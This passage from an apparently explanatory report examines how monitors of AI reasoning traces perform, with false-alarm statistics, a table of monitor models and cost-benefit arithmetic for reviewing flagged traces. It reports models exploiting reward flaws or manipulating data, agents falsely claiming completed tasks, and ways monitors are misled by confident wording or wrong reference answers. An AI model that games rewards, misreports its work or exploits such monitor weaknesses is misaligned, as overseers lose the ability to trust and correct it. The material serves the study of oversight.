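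When training narrows the range of a model's solutions, unusual traces become easier to notice but not necessarily more likely to be bad. Suppose the share of sound traces that take unusual routes falls from 75% to 2%. If the share of bad traces that do so stays at 95%, an unusual route becomes strong evidence that a trace is bad. If that share also falls to 2%, an unusual route is no evidence of this. These studies measure how varied a model's solutions are, not how often bad traces take unusual routes, so an overseer can't use them to predict which will happen.

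### Judging what a trace says

A monitor can look for particular content, such as a false step or a plan to cheat, whatever method the trace uses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their rewards or manipulate data often write explicitly in their traces that they are doing so. A sound trace should rarely contain such a statement, so the statement is much stronger evidence of a problem than an unusual method is.

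Some content monitors raise few false alarms. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested several monitors on 193 sound traces. A language model told to look for listed types of reasoning failure wrongly flagged 1.0% of them, a step-level reward model flagged 3.6%, and another method flagged 84.5%. If 1 trace in 100 were bad and each monitor caught every bad trace, about 49%, 22% and 1.2% of the flagged traces, respectively, would be bad.

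Yeadon and colleagues found higher false-alarm rates on their physics solutions, where monitors had to find errors without a reference answer. The last column is again based on the assumptions that 1 trace in 100 is bad and that the monitor would perform equally well on those traces.

| Monitor | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Chance that a flagged trace is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
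| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek's model caught more flawed traces than any other monitor, but only because it flagged nearly every trace. For the weakest monitors, a flag based on a trace's content is no more informative than the hypothetical flag for taking an unusual route.

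Content monitors can also mistake a difference for an error. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors a wrong reference answer and told them it was known to be correct. The share of sound traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step within the argument instead of the conclusion. The monitors had apparently reported errors to explain why the trace's answer differed from the reference. An overseer who wants an independent check of the reasoning should therefore run the monitor without a reference answer first.

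Confident wording can mislead monitors in the other direction. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed tasks when they hadn't. Language models that judged the transcripts gave more credit to confident claims, whether or not they were true. Given a random false claim of success and a random true one, the best judge would rank the false one as more suspicious no more than 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. A simple program that used word patterns did so 83% of the time.

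This is some support for judging form, but the program had learned from labelled examples which patterns are more common in false claims. It was estimating the relevant ratio and did not treat every unusual transcript as suspect.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested more directly whether unusualness is a sign of failure. They measured how far each run of a customer-service agent was from successful runs. Differences in the text barely separated failures from successes (55%, on the same scale), although they did much better (81%) on an earlier set of runs in which a different model played the customer. Differences in the agent's internal states worked better on the main set (79%). But if a monitor using those internal differences flagged 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its alarms would be real failures when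 5% of runs failed, and 6% when 1% failed.

Asking a monitor for evidence makes its alarms easier to check. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a monitor has to name the type of problem, quote the passage or give its step number, and explain the connection. "Each pair adds up to 100" would meet that standard, but "this trace uses telescoping" would not. However, the paper counts any flag on a correct answer as a false alarm and uses such cases as bad examples when training monitors, so a monitor trained this way could learn to accept trace 5.

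Training a model against traces that look suspicious can make its later traces less informative.

### When an unusual trace still deserves review

A 1.3% chance of a problem can justify a review if the review takes little effort and a missed problem would do great harm. Suppose catching a bad trace is worth the effort of 1,000 reviews, and reviewers always recognize bad traces. Reviewing a flagged trace is then worth the effort of about 13 reviews on average. This is a good reason to review unusual traces, but the overseer should then review the ordinary ones too, since even a 0.2% chance of a problem justifies the effort.

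The flag for an unusual route affects whether to review a trace only when missing a problem is between about 80 and 500 times as bad as having to do a review. Within that range, the overseer can skip the quarter of traces that take the usual route and still catch 95% of the bad traces. The flag for a step that does not follow is useful over a proportionally much wider range, when missing a problem is from about 4 to 240 times as bad as having to do a review.

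Sometimes the response to a flag is automatic. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studies what happens when a monitor's alarm makes a model reconsider a step. It calculates that in some cases a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy. Suppose reconsidering fixes 30% of bad traces and spoils 5% of sound ones. If p is the share of alarms that are right, the policy helps when

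p × 0.30 > (1 − p) × 0.05,

which means that p must be above about 14%. The flag for a step that does not follow meets this condition, but the flag for an unusual route does not.

Frequent false alarms cause other problems. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from common agent safety monitors were for safe runs, and warns that people may stop responding to alarms. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

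*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* goes further and filters out steps that few sampled traces share, on the grounds that most traces won't contain the same error. This can remove isolated mistakes, but it could also remove telescoping if only one trace in the sample uses it. Narrowing makes it more likely that only one will. Trace 4's rarity is a better reason to read it than to reject it, especially since its unusual first line is quick to check.
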